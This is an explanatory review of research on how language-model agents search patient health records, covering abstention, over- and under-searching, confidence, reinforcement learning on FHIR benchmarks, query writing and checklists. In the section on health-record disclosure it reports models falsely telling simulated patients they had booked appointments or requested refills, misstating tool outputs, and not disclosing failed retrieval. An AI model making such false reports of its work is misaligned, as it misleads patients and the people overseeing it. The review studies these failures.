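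The strongest models abstained least, even when the tool reported that it had found nothing. This is less alarming given that Opus 5.5 answered 41% of the questions correctly from memory. No model can remember a private patient's creatinine level, so Sonnet and Opus might abstain more often when asked about a patient's chart, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Both models that Chandradevan and colleagues tested with an empty list abstained more often than when they got irrelevant passages. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 14% to 91%, and Haiku's rose from 28% to about 49%. A FHIR search that returns nothing may therefore be safer than a tool that returns every record of the wrong type, as happened with the ostomy question.

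### Stopping too soon and too late

Search agents sometimes stop searching too early and sometimes search more than they need to. *HALT* (2026) reports that an agent with 7 billion parameters stopped before its evidence was complete on 51%, 64% and 79% of the questions in three datasets. In *SAAS* (2026), two agents trained to search did so on almost every question they could have answered without searching. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models made an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough.

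In the last figure, the ideal time to stop is when a model first reached the right answer. The model has no confirmation at that moment that its answer is right, so some of the extra searches may be sensible checks.

The definitions of the two errors also differ in how well they fit medical records. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts a search as unnecessary if the model could have given the same answer from memory and its earlier steps. It counts any step without a search that leads to a wrong answer as a failure to search, so it includes reasoning errors too. Memory can't replace the first search of a patient's chart, so high rates of unnecessary searching on general-knowledge questions don't mean that models will request enough records.

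In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents stop because of what they find. They gave agents eight actions in which to answer each question and sometimes made the search tool return text about something else. When asked, the models called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it answered 114 of them correctly when the software forced it to answer at that point.

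Part of this persistence was reasonable, since the basic prompt didn't mention the limit on actions. But when the researchers stated the limit, the smaller models still mostly waited until the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, the models waited twice as long and did no better. A written rule to stop after five useless results helped only partly. When the software enforced the rule, Haiku's average success rose from 50% to 60%.

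When a model doesn't act on its own assessment of the evidence, it can keep searching a broken source or make the opposite error and request too few records. In OncoRounds, GPT-OSS 20B wrote that it needed a gene test and then never requested it. The model had recognized that its search was incomplete, so this wasn't search satisficing.

### Does confidence track completeness?

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell how much they have found. The researchers divided Wikipedia articles and surveys of machine-learning research into passages. They gave six models the same partial collections of passages and asked what share of each document the passages covered.

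Four of the six models gave estimates that were less accurate than guessing the average every time. All six overestimated when they had almost none of the data, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported near-complete coverage at that point. Kim and colleagues also calculated the margin each model's Wikipedia estimates needed to include the true share 90% of the time. It was 38 percentage points in either direction for the best model, GPT-oss-120b, and 74 for Gemini, so a Gemini estimate of 50% was consistent with any true share.

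The models are small or old, and the task is somewhat unfair because a model can't determine how long an editor made an article. A patient's chart presents the same difficulty.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests why searching makes models overconfident. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a web search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as "due diligence" even if the results are poor. Training may add to the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

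### Abstention and disclosure with health records

Some studies of health records measure whether models report that the data aren't enough to answer the question. In the experiment by Cuturrufo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna often didn't report this.

*M3* (2025), which tests a language-model interface to a hospital database, includes 100 questions that the database can't answer. The model, gpt-oss-20b, answered 15 of them from general knowledge instead of abstaining. In other cases, it ran a valid query but described the result as something else. Users might find this error harder to detect because the number does come from the database.

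*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) checked what models told simulated patients against the log of the models' tool calls. Ten models each held 1,200 conversations and could use 15 tools, for example to book appointments or request refills. The weakest open-weight models sometimes claimed to have taken clinical actions with no matching tool call. Qwen3-Next-80B often said it had booked appointments or requested refills when no tool had run.

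The strongest models never said they had finished a task when they hadn't made the corresponding tool call. But they sometimes misreported a tool's output. For example, Claude models told a patient that an appointment on July 3 was on July 2. GPT-OSS-120B rarely claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't, despite its low overall score, so avoiding such claims doesn't depend only on general ability. Vatanparvar and colleagues don't report how often each model made these false claims.

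PatientAgentBench gives every model the patient's profile, including medications, at the start, so it doesn't measure whether models retrieve enough records. Its closest measure is the triage score, which partly depends on asking enough questions before acting. Depending on the model, between 32% and 88% of conversations passed. Two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also served as the judges, although clinicians' triage scores were within one point of theirs in 84% of cases.

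Comparing a model's claims with the log could also test whether it accurately reports which parts of a patient's chart it has read. If a model tells a patient that it has reviewed all their lab results, the log shows whether it requested them. A false claim of this kind is worse than saying nothing because it gives the patient a reason not to check. None of these studies measures how often models tell users which records they didn't look at.

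A simple instruction can make a model more likely to disclose a failed call. Sethi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The instruction is unlikely to help much when a model requests too few records, because a model that never requested the kidney tests has no failed call to report.

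### Can a model know what it has not seen?

One might argue that it is unfair to expect a model to report a gap, because it can't know about a record it has never seen. This is true of the record's contents, but the model can find out that the record exists. In FHIR, this query returns only the number of Observations for patient 123:

`Observation?patient=123&_summary=count`

In the kidney example, the query would return 400, and the same query for Conditions would return ten. A model that had fetched only the three MedicationRequests could then report that it had read none of the other 410 records. Counts can also help detect a faulty query. If a search for one code finds nothing in a chart with thousands of Observations, the code may be wrong.

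Counts have limits. Most of the 400 Observations have nothing to do with the kidneys, so a large number of unread records doesn't prove that the model needs any of them. The three Medications might not appear in a count for the patient, because they aren't linked directly to a patient. No count includes records at another hospital or shows an allergy that a doctor mentioned only in a note.

Kim and colleagues tested a more detailed inventory that showed models the structure of each article, with "[MISSING]" in place of every passage the model hadn't found. With the same number of queries, Qwen3-235B found 57.6% of the Wikipedia passages instead of 41.0%, and GPT-oss-120b found 52.8% instead of 38.5%. All six models improved, though Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only 4 points. The structure probably also helped models guess what the missing passages were about, which a bare count wouldn't do.

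Even with the inventory, Qwen missed 42% of the passages. The Stanford app's model also had a list of the available records, but it answered a question about lab results without requesting any.

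## Can training or system design close the gap?

Training and better system design can both substantially raise scores on health-record benchmarks. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from retrieving records that models would otherwise miss, because most studies score only the final answers.

### Reinforcement learning on FHIR-AgentBench

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. Knorr and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, this way on questions from FHIR-AgentBench. The model had six turns per question and two tools, one that fetched all of a patient's resources of a given type and one that ran Python code on them.

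An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final answer had the right format and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged it correct, and 0 otherwise. The judge agreed with a physician on 96% of 424 answers. The reward didn't depend on which records the model had fetched.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question:

1. The model attempts the question eight times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
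2. Each attempt *i* gets its reward, r_i.
3. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, which shows how it did compared with the group.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the text in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Limits on each adjustment prevent abrupt changes.

The formula for the advantage is:

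advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question. The most successful version of the training left such questions out and reached 77% correct answers, compared with 64% and 62% for two versions that kept them.

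Every word the model writes in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the model fetches the wrong records but guesses the right answer, training reinforces the bad search along with the guess.

### What the model learned

These are the shares of correct answers on 424 validation questions:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.7% |
| o4-mini | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% |
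| GLM-5 | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 76.7% |

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, over 90 times as many as Qwen3-8B. The untrained Qwen3-8B also had 12 turns per question, and the trained version did much better with 6. But only the trained version had practiced on this benchmark, so the table shows the value of specialization and doesn't show that Qwen3-8B is the better agent in general. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to submit an answer in time, since a run without an answer counts as wrong.

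The model first learned to answer that no matching record existed. This was correct for 110 of the 424 questions, so a model that always answered "none" without opening the chart would score 26%, more than the untrained model did. Later in training, it learned to answer questions that required data, but became somewhat worse at those with no matching record.

The trained model never learned to match prescriptions to their drugs reliably, though Knorr and colleagues expect longer training to help. Retrying would help little, because the model got 20% of all questions wrong on all five attempts.

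Knorr and colleagues report correctness but not recall, so the effect on retrieval is uncertain. The trained model answered about 325 questions correctly. At most 110 of these were empty questions, so it answered at least about 215 of the other 314 (68%) correctly. It must have had the necessary records for those, apart from any lucky guesses.

But untrained models may already retrieve that much. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with several calls and code had a recall of 0.81, or about 0.75 without the empty questions, but answered only 47% of the questions correctly. Training may therefore have worked mostly by teaching Qwen3-8B to use records it was already fetching. Measuring recall before and after training would show whether it did, and this is possible because FHIR-AgentBench lists the records each question needs.

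### One hospital's data

FHIR-AgentBench has no training set, so Knorr and colleagues had to divide its questions into training and validation sets themselves. They don't explain how, or whether the two sets shared patients. All the questions come from the same 80 templates and concern the same 100 patients. If they divided the questions at random and trained on all those not used for validation, the average patient would have about 25 training questions and four validation questions. The model could then have learned facts about individual patients, such as when they were in the hospital, and would have practiced nearly every template.

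However Knorr, Bremer and Schweingruber (2026) split the data in *FHIR Agents*, all of it came from one hospital database and used its particular codes. They write that the model discovers how the data are organized "in this specific server", and that every FHIR server is somewhat unique. They suggest adapting the training to each hospital, which could work well, but each hospital would need a large set of questions with known answers. They didn't test the trained model on a second server, so its 77% result may not carry over to another hospital.

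### When reinforcement learning fails

Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results with the same method in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*. They trained Qwen3-8B on tasks from MedAgentBench and its successor, where an agent might have to check a patient's potassium level and order a supplement if it is low. Many patients need no order, so an agent that did nothing passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks. Within 200 training steps, the model no longer passed any task that required it to act. Knorr and colleagues' model similarly learned to answer "none" at first, but it went on to learn the harder questions.

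Mantravadi and colleagues then removed most of the tasks that required no action, which reduced the score a model could get by doing nothing to 8.9%. On 107 tasks held out of training, the untrained model passed 16.6% and the model trained with GRPO passed 18.2%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, raised the score to 34.1%.

They give two reasons for the difference. First, the untrained model never succeeded at 10 of the 19 types of task they evaluated, so its attempts at those tasks all earned similar rewards and it had little to learn from. Second, some orders require an exact code that the model can't find by trial and error but that a worked example shows. This problem is less serious for retrieval, since an agent that doesn't know a hospital's code for respiratory rate can fetch some Observations and read the code there.

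The training was also very short. The model went through 401 tasks once, with four attempts at each, or about 1,600 attempts. Knorr and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with at least eight attempts per step, or at least 24,000 attempts. The 18.2% is therefore weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

Reinforcement learning can make agents use their tools less. Jeong (2026), in *Healthcare AI GYM For Medical Agents*, trained agents on more than 3,600 tasks from ten clinical areas and found that multi-step work degraded into long single-turn answers. A reward for the final answer doesn't directly encourage a model to keep requesting data. Adding recall to the reward might help, but a model could then learn to request every record, so the reward would probably have to include precision too.

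### Letting a program search the chart

Another approach is to have the model write a query that a program runs on the patient's whole chart. The model then doesn't have to request records or fit them into its context window. *FHIRPath-QA* tests this with FHIRPath, a query language for FHIR data. When writing queries, o4-mini used about 1,600 tokens per question, compared with 630,000 when it retrieved and read the records.

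The savings didn't make the models much more accurate. The table shows results for questions in clinicians' wording. Runs failed when the records were too long for the model or the query was invalid, and these runs count as wrong:

| Model | Reading records: correct | Reading records: failed | Writing a query: correct | Writing a query: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33% | 36% | 35% | 9% |
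| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 17% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 46% | 25% | 2% |

A valid query can still miss the right records. In one example, a patient asked how many times they "took" potassium chloride. The model's query counted prescriptions and returned 0. The correct answer was 1, because the hospital had recorded the dose under another resource type, MedicationAdministration. The program had access to the whole chart, but nothing in the result showed that the query was too narrow.

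Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 27% to 79% on new wordings of question types it had seen in training. On the whole test set, the fine-tuned model scored 73% with clinicians' wording and 66% with patients' wording. Accuracy also improved on new types of question about familiar resources, but it fell on questions about resource types that weren't in the training data, which the model became worse at querying.

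GPT-4o-mini generalized better to new patients. When its training examples came from only 10 of the 100 patients, it still scored 70% and 62% on the two kinds of wording, so it must have done well on many patients it had never seen. This makes it somewhat less likely that Knorr and colleagues' result is explained by the same patients appearing in both training and test data. The comparison is loose, though, because their model read the patients' records during training, while GPT-4o-mini only wrote queries.

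People could also organize the data in advance. *Why do AI Agents Fail on EHR Data?* (Ramesh, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 calculated a patient's total fluid output. It searched the record descriptions for "output", "void" and "urine", missed the fluid recorded under "Foley catheter", and answered 7,015 ml instead of 7,515 ml. Ramesh proposes deciding beforehand which codes count as fluid output and putting those records in a single table. This would prevent the error, but doing it for every clinical concept would take a lot of work. Ramesh, whose company sells health-data services, didn't test the idea.

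### Checklists

A checklist leaves the model less freedom to decide what to request. For the kidney question, it could require the prescriptions, the drugs they refer to, the recent creatinine results and the diagnoses. Liu and colleagues told their agents to retrieve all relevant data, which is a much weaker instruction because the model still has to decide what is relevant. The checklists in *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) are somewhat more specific than this, as they list broad categories for each stage of a hospital stay, such as history and admission assessment for the first.

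Cuturrufo and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can follow exact search requirements. In their experiment, they edited the records of 74 real patients to create each kind of evidence, then told GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra every search and citation that the scoring required. The models completed the required search in 1,775 of 1,776 cases.

Even so, both models succeeded on only about 63% of the tasks, and nearly all the remaining errors were errors of interpretation. When the researchers also explained how to interpret each record's status, such as whether it counted for or against a claim, success rose to 97% for Luna and 99% for Terra.

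Every version of the experiment included the search instructions, so it doesn't show how many searches the models would have skipped without them. The questions were also simple to search for, and the models didn't need to find a hospital visit first. Some of the improvement came from learning the benchmark's own labels. In the 296 runs where the chart lacked evidence, the models gave the right label once without the rules and every time with them.

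Checklists suit routine questions best, because someone has to know in advance what the answer requires. For an unusual diagnosis, the most important test may not be on any standard list. Where a list exists, software could block an answer until the model has made every search on it. This would keep the model from skipping a listed search, although a search could still use the wrong code.

### A second look for omissions

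A system could also have a model check the finished work for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested such a check on AI-written clinical notes. The first check flagged facts as missing from the notes, but when 299 of them were re-examined, 79 turned out to be present.

This hardly affected the overall results. The system detected 18.3% of omissions with the second look and 17.6% without it, and the second look accounted for 32% of the cost of checking a note. The second look was designed to correct false alarms, so a step that searched for further omissions might do better.

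Retrieval gaps would be even harder to catch this way, because the checker would also need a list of the records in the chart or permission to search it.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Microsoft built MAI-DxO to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who work through a case step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in a study published in *Science* that October, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

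These scores are impressive for a system that has to gather its own information, but they don't show how much the panel improves its choice of questions. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that performance depends strongly on the underlying model and that the panel adds little in emergency cases. The comparison with doctors favors the system, because hospitals would normally involve specialists in cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish how patients would fare. Microsoft plans to test the system in a Boston hospital.

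Ordering tests also differs from searching a chart. A new scan costs money and may carry risks, so it makes sense for MAI-DxO to limit its requests, but looking up an old scan costs almost nothing. An agent that reads charts should therefore make more requests than an agent that orders tests, as long as it can ignore irrelevant results.

### Newer models without special training

Newer models do better on FHIR-AgentBench without training on it, but the published gains are moderate. With Knorr and colleagues' tools, GLM-5 scored 12 points higher than the older o4-mini. Ramesh reports 65% for Claude Opus 4.5, but with different tools and on only 20 questions. With so few questions, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

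Progress looks even slower on the corrected version of MedAgentBench, where GPT-4o passed 74.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 78.7%. The breakdown by task type suggests that on tasks requiring action, GPT-4o passed 67% rather than the reported 75%, and GPT-5.5 passed 73% rather than 77%, but the difference between them is still small.

The interface mattered far more. Mantravadi and colleagues got those scores with the benchmark's original software, in which models write out web requests as text. When they ran GPT-5.5 with the standard tool-calling format they used for training, it passed only about 16% of the training tasks, roughly the same share as the untrained Qwen3-8B passed on the held-out tasks. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect a poor fit between the model and the software. Because the interfaces differed, the fine-tuned model's 34.1% also isn't comparable with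 GPT-5.5's 78.7%.

The results from late 2026 depend heavily on how much the researchers tell the model. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 97% of one set of Cuturrufo and colleagues' tasks, in which it had all the rules for searching and interpretation. It succeeded on 41% of the other set, in which it had to find the right hospital visit and work out the rules itself. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the rules don't explain the whole difference. But Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, showed a similar weakness on KlinikeBench. It often skipped necessary calls when it had to decide for itself what each consultation required.
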